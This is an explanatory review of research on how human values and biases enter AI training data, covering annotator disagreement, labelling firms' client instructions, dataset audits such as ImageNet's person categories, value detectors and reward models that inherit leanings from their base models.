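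A developer who simply hired more Black annotators might therefore change the labels less than expected. Knowledge of the dialect may be a better criterion for choosing annotators. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which tested software that detects emotions, took its labels for tweets rich in the dialect only from African American annotators who were fluent in it.

Recent studies disagree about how much group membership explains differences in labels. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that ethnicity and gender consistently help to explain polarized toxicity labels. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that people outside the group a comment targeted rated comments about Asians as less toxic than members of the group did, but rated comments about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic.

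In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels for sexism, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator. Both results can hold because group membership can matter a lot for borderline tweets but very little across a whole dataset. If a white annotator has a 20% chance of calling a borderline tweet sexist, a Black annotator has a 58% chance at that odds ratio. For a tweet that almost nobody finds sexist, the same ratio raises a 1% chance to only about 5%.

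Two groups of annotators can also give similar average scores while objecting to different comments. In a large hate speech dataset from Berkeley, white annotators' average score was 0.07 and non-white annotators' was 0.03, on a scale where scores typically varied by more than 2 points. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) therefore compares which cues in the text went with higher ratings in each group.

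Members of the same group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out that members of a community can have very different attitudes to slurs that some of them have reclaimed, so a label from "the in-group" may hide disagreement just as any other majority label may. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar attributes explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), the effects seem strongest when the topic concerns the annotator's own identity, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic content.

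*Who and What?* (2026) found that only two annotator characteristics predicted toxicity ratings across all three ways of splitting its data. These were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they thought a platform should remove it. This suggests that an annotator's own views predict ratings better than their group does, but it doesn't explain much, because wanting a post removed is close to calling it toxic.

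A language model that labels text has no ethnicity or upbringing to explain its judgements. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard American English, and all 19 rated them as less professional. The average toxicity gap was small. The models came from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China, so one company's instructions can't explain the pattern. The study attributes it to attitudes in the training data. If that is right, a model's label can repeat a common prejudice that can't be traced to any particular person.

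### The client's instructions

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) argue that researchers focus too much on annotators' personal biases and too little on the people who employ them. For the study, they spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid the legal minimum of US$1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia employed refugees and migrants from the Middle East and paid them per image.

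In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled faces for a recognition system on mobile phones. The client's email told them to mark each person as male or female, choose one of four age bands, and choose an ethnicity from Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, although nearly all of the company's workers came from there. When a researcher asked how anyone could tell from a photo whether a woman was over 65, the annotator managing the project zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" None of his colleagues had asked him any questions about the task. The company's founder said of its clients that, in cases of doubt, "we usually obey everything that they say".

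A team in Buenos Aires had to work without such instructions. A potential client wanted it to classify vehicles in footage from a petrol station but provided no categories. The annotators settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car. The analyst in charge of quality said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". One reviewer recalled being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

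Pay and deadlines discouraged workers from arguing and made them welcome clear instructions, which let them finish faster and worry less about redoing the job. At both companies, managers and annotators understood quality to mean doing what the client expected.

In *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, a plain-language summary from the Lamarr Institute, Miceli and Schuessler write that differences in power shape such datasets "much more than annotators' subjectivities". The fieldwork can't show this, because nobody measured how much the labels varied with differences in power or with annotators' subjectivities. The researchers also chose companies with clear hierarchies, partly so that they could trace decisions to particular people, and a client's influence should be easiest to find in such companies.

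Other evidence suggests that instructions strongly influence labels but don't fully determine them. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly increased annotators' agreement about which tweets were hateful. But Sap and colleagues note that some hate speech datasets are biased against African American English even though their annotators received detailed definitions. A client can define "abusive" but still depends on annotators to understand each tweet.

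Clients may also have given little thought to their own judgements. The founder in Sofia thought that her clients would probably not want to spend time or money on ethical questions, and an intern there suspected that they preferred a company that didn't ask too many. Miceli and colleagues want clients to record whose reasoning shaped the categories, who settled disagreements and who decided that a label was correct. Later users could then tell whether a label was based on a carefully considered policy or a hastily written email.

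### Answers without a settled opinion

Developers train chatbots on datasets of human preferences through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the answers recorded in these datasets may not be real preferences. It draws on sixty years of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

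Four proposed tests check whether an annotator's answer reflects a stable preference. The annotator should rate an item similarly on different occasions, when it is reworded, and when the options are reordered. Their answers to different questions about the same value should also be consistent.

They applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those cases the prompt, reply and model were identical, and the team sorted these into four types.

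| Type | Cases | Example of one person's ratings | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
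| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the inconsistent repeats, not of all ratings. The team also reports that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude, but this is nearly true by definition, because they used the content to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

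The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

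Inconsistency also affected the final labels. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person.

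The reversals show how much the labels depend on who stays in the dataset, but not that the new labels are better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt at 95 will look very consistent, while someone who tries to distinguish between prompts has more chances to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent people could therefore leave too many who call nearly everything harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

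### An absent value or a hard question?

The annotator who scored the reactor prompts 100 and 0 may care deeply about nuclear accidents. "Ignoring alarms" sounds dangerous to anyone, but a person who knows little about reactors could think "maximize power" is an ordinary engineering goal. The inconsistency would then come from a lack of knowledge. The pathologists who disagreed about rat livers in Douglas's example faced a similar difficulty, and nobody would infer that they didn't care about public health.

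The three ratings of a greeting are better evidence of an absent preference, because "Hello" is not hard to judge. They are also less worrying, since few people need a settled view on greetings. But they can still cause harm if a developer trains a model on them as though they recorded a real preference.

The question about Kanye lies in between. A neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive, and an annotator who values both fairness and frankness will rate it differently depending on which they are thinking of at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say that constructed preferences carry some information about what a person cares about.

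To separate these explanations, researchers could ask again, but explain the technical terms, allow more time and offer "no opinion" as an answer. If the low rating for the reactor prompt rose once the annotator understood it, the question had been too difficult. If people chose "no opinion" or kept changing their ratings, they would be more likely to have no preference. If their answers depended reliably on whether the researchers had just mentioned fairness or frankness, they would probably hold both values but have no fixed way of weighing them.

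### Agreement on a word

Tests of consistency don't detect when annotators interpret the same question differently, as long as each annotator answers reliably. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found signs of this problem in another part of PRISM, where 1,500 people from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI should behave.

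One researcher coded all the answers for the values each person requested or rejected, using a list adapted from earlier research. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and the next most common was at 23%.

Most people who asked for truthfulness used words such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining them. Those who said more had different standards. Some wanted the AI to present all sides so that users could decide, some wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed science, and others wanted it to state unpopular truths and reject "political correctness". When experts agree but a vocal minority does not, an answer that satisfies one of these people may strike another as false balance or censorship.

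People were divided on other values. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of those who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Many requests were conditional, such as that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". An annotator who only picks the better of two answers can't express such a condition.

The percentages show what came to mind for English-speaking crowd workers in answers averaging only 40 words, not everything people wanted. The half who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still didn't want an AI that lies. The two researchers also agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed (a kappa of 0.49), so the figures partly depend on who coded the answers. Still, people can evidently describe some of what they want from a chatbot, even if they may have no stable rating for a particular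 reply. They may hold a general value without knowing how to apply it.

### Modelling each annotator

If disagreement between annotators reflects something real, recording a single label per item loses information. Older statistical methods assume that every item has one true label and estimate how reliably each annotator finds it. Xu and Jurgens describe a shift towards methods that try to predict the disagreement itself.

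Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, built a model of this kind from 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral content. For the value of care, for example, an annotator could say that a tweet expressed care, its opposite (harm), or neither. The model works in three steps:

1. A language model called BERT turns the tweet into 768 numbers that represent its wording and context.
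2. The next part of the network turns these into a base score for each possible answer, which is the same for every annotator.
3. An "annotator layer" adds that annotator's own adjustments, and a standard formula converts the results into probabilities.

Suppose a tweet gets base scores of 1.0 for care, 0 for harm and 1.2 for neither. The adjustments below are invented.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
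|---|---|---|
| Adjustments for care, harm, neither | +0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 |
| Adjusted scores | 1.5, 0, 0.7 | 0.5, 0, 1.7 |
| Probability of answering "care" | 60% | 20% |
| Predicted answer | care | neither |

The model learns the adjustments by comparing its predictions with each annotator's answers. A more powerful version gives each annotator separate weights for 256 features of the tweet, so it can learn that someone reacts strongly to some kinds of wording but not others.

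The team measured success with the F1 score, which combines how many of a label's cases a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. Without an annotator layer, the average score for predicting individual answers was 62.6. The simple adjustments raised it to 66.8, and the more powerful version reached 72.8. Some of the disagreement was therefore predictable rather than random.

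Predictable differences between annotators may not reflect different moral views. The model performed about as well when the team replaced the simple learned adjustments with figures for how often each annotator used each label. An annotator who rarely chose "harm" might have had a high moral threshold or a cautious habit. Some annotators also never labelled the same tweets, so what looks like a personal perspective could partly come from the topics they received.

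### Calibrating to people who share a value

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) model groups of judgements that seem to share a value. They aim for calibration, meaning that when a model gives a probability of 70%, the answer should be "yes" about 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about every group. Suppose half the annotators give priority to protection from harm and call 80% of a set of comments unsafe, while the other half give priority to free expression and call 20% of them unsafe. A model that always gives a probability of 50% matches the overall average but is off by 30 percentage points for each half.

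Their method first groups the labels, either by clustering the reasons annotators wrote, by matching those reasons to an established list of values, or by using annotators' traits, such as age and ethnicity. When it uses reasons, one person's labels can fall into different groups, so the method doesn't depend on each person always judging by the same value.

The model then combines a numerical representation of the text with one for the group, and predicts how that group would answer. Training penalizes the model for wrong predictions, and adds a second penalty when its predictions for a group don't match that group's actual mix of answers. The second penalty discourages the 50% compromise in the example.

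One test used 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model trained on majority labels scored 0.66 at ranking the ratings. A model with a separate output for each annotator scored 0.70, and the new method, using groups based on demographic traits, scored 0.76. It was also nearly perfectly calibrated across the groups. On a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the gain was much smaller, from 61% to 64% accuracy.

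Some of the other results probably overstate how well the method works. When it groups labels by annotators' written reasons, it also uses those reasons to choose the group during testing. A reason such as "this violates the right to life" reveals a lot about the answer the model is supposed to predict. The safety test is more convincing because age and ethnicity reveal much less about any single answer.

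### A filter still has to choose

A content filter must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if its model can predict many perspectives. Ren and colleagues admit that many applications need a single label. They produced one by averaging the predictions for all 23 annotators, but their more powerful model then did substantially worse than a model trained on combined labels from the start. Most of those annotators had never seen the tweet being classified, and some had labelled only tweets on other topics.

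Even if a model predicted each group's judgements accurately, a platform would still have to decide how much weight to give each group. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 80% of people who prioritise protection from harm would remove a comment, as would 30% of those who prioritise free expression, and the platform removes comments when the weighted average is above 50%. If it weights the two groups equally, the average is 55% and it removes the comment. If it gives the first group a weight of 30% and the second 70%, the average is 45% and it keeps the comment. The platform can't work out from the labels which weights are fair. According to Xu and Jurgens, research in this area mostly describes how well models serve different groups and seldom addresses how models ought to treat those groups.

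Developers of some products don't have to settle on a single answer. A chatbot could sound human for users who like that and formal for the rest. A platform could send comments its groups disagree about to a moderator, or let each community set its own weights. Personal settings work less well when the harm falls on someone else, since they do little for the target of an insult if they reflect only the preferences of the person who wrote it.

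Xu and Jurgens also describe jury learning, a method that predicts individual votes and lets a developer choose the make-up of the jury. A forum could give half the seats to people a comment targets, or to speakers of the author's dialect. The forum's members could then see the jury's make-up and object to it.

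## Can value content be read from a dataset?

Few datasets come with a record of who judged each item and why. To find out what values went into one, an auditor can read what its makers wrote about it, examine its categories, or tag its items by the values they seem to express. These methods also test Pitt's claim that nobody can identify values empirically from an artefact.

### What the makers wrote

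In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna studied the documentation of computer-vision datasets, which developers use to train software that recognizes faces, objects and scenes. From a collection of 487 datasets, they took the 13 most cited and a sample of 100 others, and analysed the 114 publications describing them. They coded 95 variables, such as whether a paper mentioned annotators' pay, and collected the sentences in which the datasets' creators praised their data or defended a choice. They concluded that the field favours four values at the expense of four others.

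| Favoured | Neglected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care, meaning slower and more thoughtful work | One team advertised a total labelling cost of under $250 |
| Universality | Contextuality, a focus on particular tasks, places or audiences | One team called its age estimator "universal" because its photos came from all over the internet |
| Impartiality | Positionality, openness about one's own social and political standpoint | One team called its photos "unbiased" because no vision researcher had taken or selected them |
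| Work on models | Work on data | 97 of the 114 papers presented a new algorithm |

Some of the evidence comes from explicit statements. Researchers who built a dataset of faces before and after plastic surgery wrote that privacy concerns made such pictures extremely difficult to collect, so they took them from the web. They evidently knew about the privacy concerns and considered the dataset more important.

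Other evidence comes from what papers leave out, which Scheuerman and colleagues treat as a sign of what their authors do not value. Of 63 papers on datasets with human annotators, only four mentioned whether the annotators were paid. Of 100 datasets containing people, only five came with any mention of an ethics review.

A single paper's silence about fair pay is weak evidence that its team didn't care about it. Suppose 32 of the 63 teams cared about fair pay, but only four teams, all among those 32, mentioned it. Then 28 of the 59 silent teams also cared, so learning that a paper doesn't mention pay would lower the chance that its team cared only from 51% to 47%.

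If papers across a whole field leave out the same information, that is better evidence than an omission in one paper, though mainly of what reviewers and editors expected. Scheuerman and colleagues say that individual authors are not solely responsible. One could test this at conferences that start to require information about pay. If authors readily supply it, they probably left it out earlier by convention.

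The four contrasts also depend on who did the reading. The researchers checked samples of each other's coding but did not formally measure their agreement, and they accept that computer-vision researchers might describe their own values differently. They consider their outside perspective a strength, and it may well be, but computer-vision researchers might have read the same enthusiasm for cheap labelling as a wish to afford more accurate data.

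### ImageNet's categories for people

Categories are part of the dataset itself, so an auditor can examine them even if the makers left no documentation. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that helped start the modern boom in image recognition. In 2009 its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English that Princeton psychologists and linguists had been building since 1985. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid crowd workers to confirm the matches. The full collection had 2,832 categories of people.

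*Excavating AI*, an essay by Crawford and Paglen that accompanied two art exhibitions, reports that ImageNet labelled a child in sunglasses "failure, loser" and a woman asleep on a plane "snob". It argues that every layer of a training set is political, from the overall classification scheme to the individual label.

WordNet, like a dictionary, lists "loser" because English speakers use the word. When ImageNet used the entry to label a photograph of a child, the word became a claim about that child. This could happen without anyone despising the child, because a picture got the label if a search engine returned it and enough workers agreed that it matched.

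*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes an audit of ImageNet by its own makers. Twelve graduate students first flagged categories that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or that could offend if misapplied, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". Crowd workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining category brought an image to mind. The team recommended against training models on any category that averaged below 4, which excluded "bookworm" (3.77) but kept "cashier" (4.20).

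| | Categories removed | Categories left | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing offensive and sensitive categories | 1,593 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing categories that are hard to picture | 1,081 | 158 | 133,697 |

The notice that ImageNet (2021) posted with the updated dataset gives a total of 2,702 removals, 28 more than these figures add up to.

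Yang and colleagues report that the team began its project in September 2018 and had disabled most downloads by January 2019, months before the first exhibition opened. So two groups with very different sympathies seem to have independently found the same fault in the same list. They disagreed about the remedy. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues.

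An auditor who reads only the names of categories will miss what is in them. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined the cleaned version of ImageNet and found that the "rapper" category contained only pictures of Black men, which its name doesn't indicate. They also found 25,593 pictures from deleted categories still in the dataset under other labels. For example, some "cover girl" pictures were now labelled "G-string".

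The audit required value judgements too. Yang and colleagues explain that a safe category is one whose label annotators did not consider offensive or sensitive, so Luccioni and Crawford are a little harsh in complaining that the team never defines "safe". But this explanation leaves open whose offence counts, and the annotators, twelve students from one department, could not settle that for everyone. The team also admits a different flaw in its test of imageability. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, probably because people can easily picture their own daughter, but a photograph of a woman does not show whose daughter she is.

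### Guessing a purpose from the categories

Crawford and Paglen's other main example was JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions. They wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognize emotions, and that it assumed a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true feelings.

Lyons (2020), who helped make the JAFFE dataset, replies in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* that his critics invented the purpose of training machine learning systems. His team took the photographs in 1996 to test a model of how people perceive facial expressions, and did not train a learning algorithm in the article that introduced them. JAFFE became a training set only when another researcher proposed a collaboration. Lyons also objects to inferring what researchers believe about emotion from the number of categories they use. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading critic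 of the theory of basic emotions, has run experiments with five expressions and a neutral face, but nobody concludes that she believes in only five emotions.

He also objects that the essay treats carefully staged photographs and pictures collected in bulk from the web as one kind of thing, and that the exhibitions showed the women's faces without their consent. In a follow-up, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) protests that a peer-reviewed journal later published the essay almost unchanged.

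Lyons has a stake in the dispute, but his account of the purpose is specific, and anyone can check it against the original article. Crawford and Paglen's description fits some later users much better than it fits the makers. An engineer who trains an emotion detector on JAFFE treats a posed frown as a sign of anger, and Lyons doubts that many such engineers have thought much about the psychology. The seven categories show what assumptions will be built into a model trained on them, but not why anyone chose those categories.

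### Tagging a preference dataset

A preference dataset may have no categories to examine, only conversations and a record of which reply won. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, developed a way to audit such data and tried it on a dataset published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It has three steps:

1. The team searched nine journals, most of them in philosophy, for articles on "human value" and grouped the values they found under seven headings.
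2. Five researchers assigned one heading to each of 6,501 items from the dataset. On a trial set of 200, their agreement was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
3. The team trained a language model called RoBERTa on these labels and used it to tag all 338,704 items. People who checked 500 of the model's tags, including some from two other datasets, judged 84% of them correct.

Two categories, "wisdom and knowledge" and "information seeking", accounted for about 66% of the Anthropic items, 84% of a dataset from OpenAI, and 93% of a dataset containing answers written by GPT-4. "Justice and human and animal rights" was the least common category in all three, at less than 2%. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will cope badly with situations that call for empathy or a sense of justice.

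Many of the tags seem to describe topics more than values. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel is tagged "wisdom and knowledge". In another item, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the winning reply suggests calling them "Wombo". The researchers condemned the reply but tagged the item "civility and tolerance", which correctly indicates that civility was at stake but not that the winning reply was uncivil.

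The figures for winning and losing replies reveal a bigger problem.

| Heading | Winning version | Losing version |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

If someone swapped the dataset's two columns, a chatbot trained on it would learn to prefer the replies that people had rejected, but the audit would report almost exactly the same values. This is partly because both columns contain the same conversations up to the final reply. RoBERTa also processed at most 128 tokens (word fragments) of each item, so in long conversations it probably never reached the final reply.

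Differences within individual pairs might still cancel out in the totals. An auditor could look for them by comparing the two replies in each pair and checking which values the preferred reply expressed more strongly. The totals alone describe what people and chatbots talked about, not what the annotators preferred.

### How a threshold changes the comparison

Even an audit that compared replies directly could get the size of a difference wrong. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested how accurately value detectors count values. Their detector looks for the 19 values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and achievement. They compared its results with expert labels for 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos.

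The detector found 39% too few mentions of values with the default threshold of 0.5, and 28% too many with the threshold that gave the best score on the usual benchmark. A third method set a separate threshold for each value, so that the detector flagged that value as often as annotators had in a separate sample. This brought the total within 1% of the experts' figure, with the same benchmark score.

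Comparisons between groups also changed. The experts found stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. The threshold tuned for the benchmark widened the gap to 8.5 points. Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from 2024, detected stimulation more often in news than in manifestos.

A little algebra explains why errors distort comparisons. Let π be the share of items that really express a value, TPR the share of those items that the detector finds, and FPR the share of the other items that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

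TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × π

If the detector makes errors at the same rates in two groups, the first FPR cancels when one group's share is subtracted from the other's:

**measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference**

Suppose 30% of winning replies and 10% of losing replies express care for the user. A detector that finds 60% of such replies and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 25% of winning replies and 15% of losing ones. The measured difference is 10 points, half the true difference of 20.

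An auditor who knew the detector's true and false positive rates could divide the measured gap by the difference between them, here 0.5, and recover the true gap of 20 points. But these rates often differ between groups. For the value "concern for justice and equality", Yeste and Rosso's detector wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences and 2.8% of news sentences. A correction that assumed equal rates gave a gap of 30.4 points, when the true gap was 10.2.

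Labelling some documents from every group by hand and correcting each group's figure separately worked better. About 20 labelled documents per group were enough to improve on simple counts for the clearest differences between languages. With all the labelled documents, about 58 per language, this method found 86% of the statistically significant differences, while simple counts found 49%.

### Who checks the detector?

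A value detector is a classifier trained on people's labels, and those labels may carry values too. In Yeste and Rosso's data, a separate team annotated each language, and the teams marked a value in 30% of the French and English sentences and 86% of the Hebrew ones. The Hebrew texts may appeal to values more often, or the Hebrew team may have seen values where others would not. A second detector could not settle this, because people would have to label its training data too.

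Obi's five researchers agreed closely after several rounds of discussion, which suggests that they could apply the seven headings consistently. Their agreement doesn't show that the headings are the right ones, or that people outside the team would use them the same way.

A detector can rely on human judgement, but it needs to be validated for a stated use. For example, to support the claim that winning replies express more care for the user than losing ones, an auditor would define care, ask people to label a sample of both kinds without knowing which replies had won, and measure the detector's errors in each group. Obi's check of 500 tags measured overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether errors were equally common in winning and losing replies.

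Validation of this kind still depends on someone's judgement, but other people can examine that judgement. A critic who thinks the definition of care is too sentimental can relabel the same sample and see whether the result holds. An auditor comparing two companies' datasets would need to check the detector again, because it might make different errors on each.

### Whether this meets Pitt's demand

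The papers that dataset makers write don't contradict Pitt, since he never denied that makers have values. The dispute over JAFFE even supports his view, because two experienced critics looked at the dataset and described a purpose that its maker rejects.

An analyst with only the ImageNet file and a knowledge of English could discover that an image of a child is labelled "failure", a word that plainly ranks people. Preference datasets show values more directly because they consist of rankings. If replies that refuse to help with a robbery consistently rank above replies that offer a plan, an analyst can see that preference without knowing who made the dataset.

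If a value is a basis for ranking, as Miller thinks, then people can sometimes identify values from a dataset, and the second step of Pitt's argument is false. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement, and neither file shows who endorsed what. WordNet's editors presumably had no opinion of the child, and the workers who approved the picture may not have had one either. Pitt can therefore still call the ranking a footprint, but he can no longer say that investigators have nothing to find.

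Investigators can also find nothing and be wrong, because some training data changes a model's preferences without containing anything that a reader would notice.

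## Can a trained model's values be traced to their source?

An investigator who finds nothing in the training data can test the trained model instead and work backwards. Reward models are a good place to start, because all they do is score answers. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model on a preference dataset. The reward model's rankings might therefore come from the people who compared the answers, or from the original language model, which had already learned from a vast amount of text.

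### A score for every word

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers determines how likely people are to prefer one to the other:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))**

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so researchers usually compare two reward models by their rankings.

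Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten reward models that anyone can download. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Because each model scored every token, sorting the scores gives its best and worst one-token answers with certainty.

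The same developer made both of the models in this table.

| | Built on Gemma | Built on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | love, wonder, hope, bliss, "sonder" | freedom, love, life, opportunity, discovery |
| Near the bottom | Hitler, murderers, slurs | fragments of computer code, jihadists, homosexuals |

("Sonder" is a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

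The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appeared mostly in harmful or rejected answers, so training lowered the scores of the words themselves. A low score alone doesn't show this, because most nouns are strange answers to the question. For example, the Gemma-based model gave "blacks" and "pathologist" exactly the same score. But the Llama-based model scored nearly all fragments of code above "homosexuals", even though they are strange answers too.

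The scores also measure more than how good something is. If they measured only that, asking for the "worst thing ever" should have reversed the ranking, but many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few non-committal ones, such as "depends", scored well on both. Most of the models also scored common words higher. For half of them, this was still true on the "greatest thing" question after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. Nobody had asked annotators to reward common words, so this bias may have come from the underlying language model.

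### The same preferences on different base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "family" and "friends". Across 27 versions of the "greatest thing" question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for 27 versions of the "worst thing" question. Even the Llama-based models, however, had more communion words than agency words among their ten best answers, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For Gemma-based models, the averages were five communion words and zero agency words.

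The team then examined the language models that developers had started from and found the same contrast in the probabilities these models assign to each possible next token. It appeared both in versions trained to follow instructions and in earlier versions that had only been through pretraining, the first broad training on text.

To find the biggest differences across the whole vocabulary, the team needed a measure that ignored tokens neither model would ever use. If Gemma gives a token probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the measure is

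**½ × (*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)**

Suppose Gemma gives "freedom" a probability of 1% and Llama gives it 30%. The difference in logs is 3.4, and multiplying it by the average probability, 15.5%, gives a measure of 0.53. Now suppose a fragment of code has a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama. The difference in logs is 6.9, twice as large, but the average probability is so small that the measure is almost zero. When the team used the models' real probabilities, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

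The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which the team trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preferences and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, the team varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and needed roughly 100,000 to overcome the gap.

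That figure doesn't hold for all reward models. Those built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, differed strikingly even after more than 630,000. Their developers used a method that preserves the language model's ability to write, and that method may also have preserved its leanings.

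The base model must have caused the difference between the trained reward models, since the team changed nothing else. But Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, their design and much else, and the experiment doesn't identify which of these differences matters. The result does mean that a reward model's scores aren't simply a summary of its annotators' judgements. A developer could recruit annotators with great care and still get a reward model that partly reflects how another company trained the base model.

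### Example answers and preferences

In post-training, a model usually learns first to imitate example answers and then from preferences between answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models at many points during both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

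Training on example answers changed the models quickly. Training a small Llama on WildChat, a dataset of real people's conversations with a chatbot, made neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely, and nearly all of this change came in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by a language model, instead made supportive answers 15 points more likely. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

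Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model in its conversations, which often refused to take sides. If so, OpenAI's caution reached other companies' models through a public dataset.

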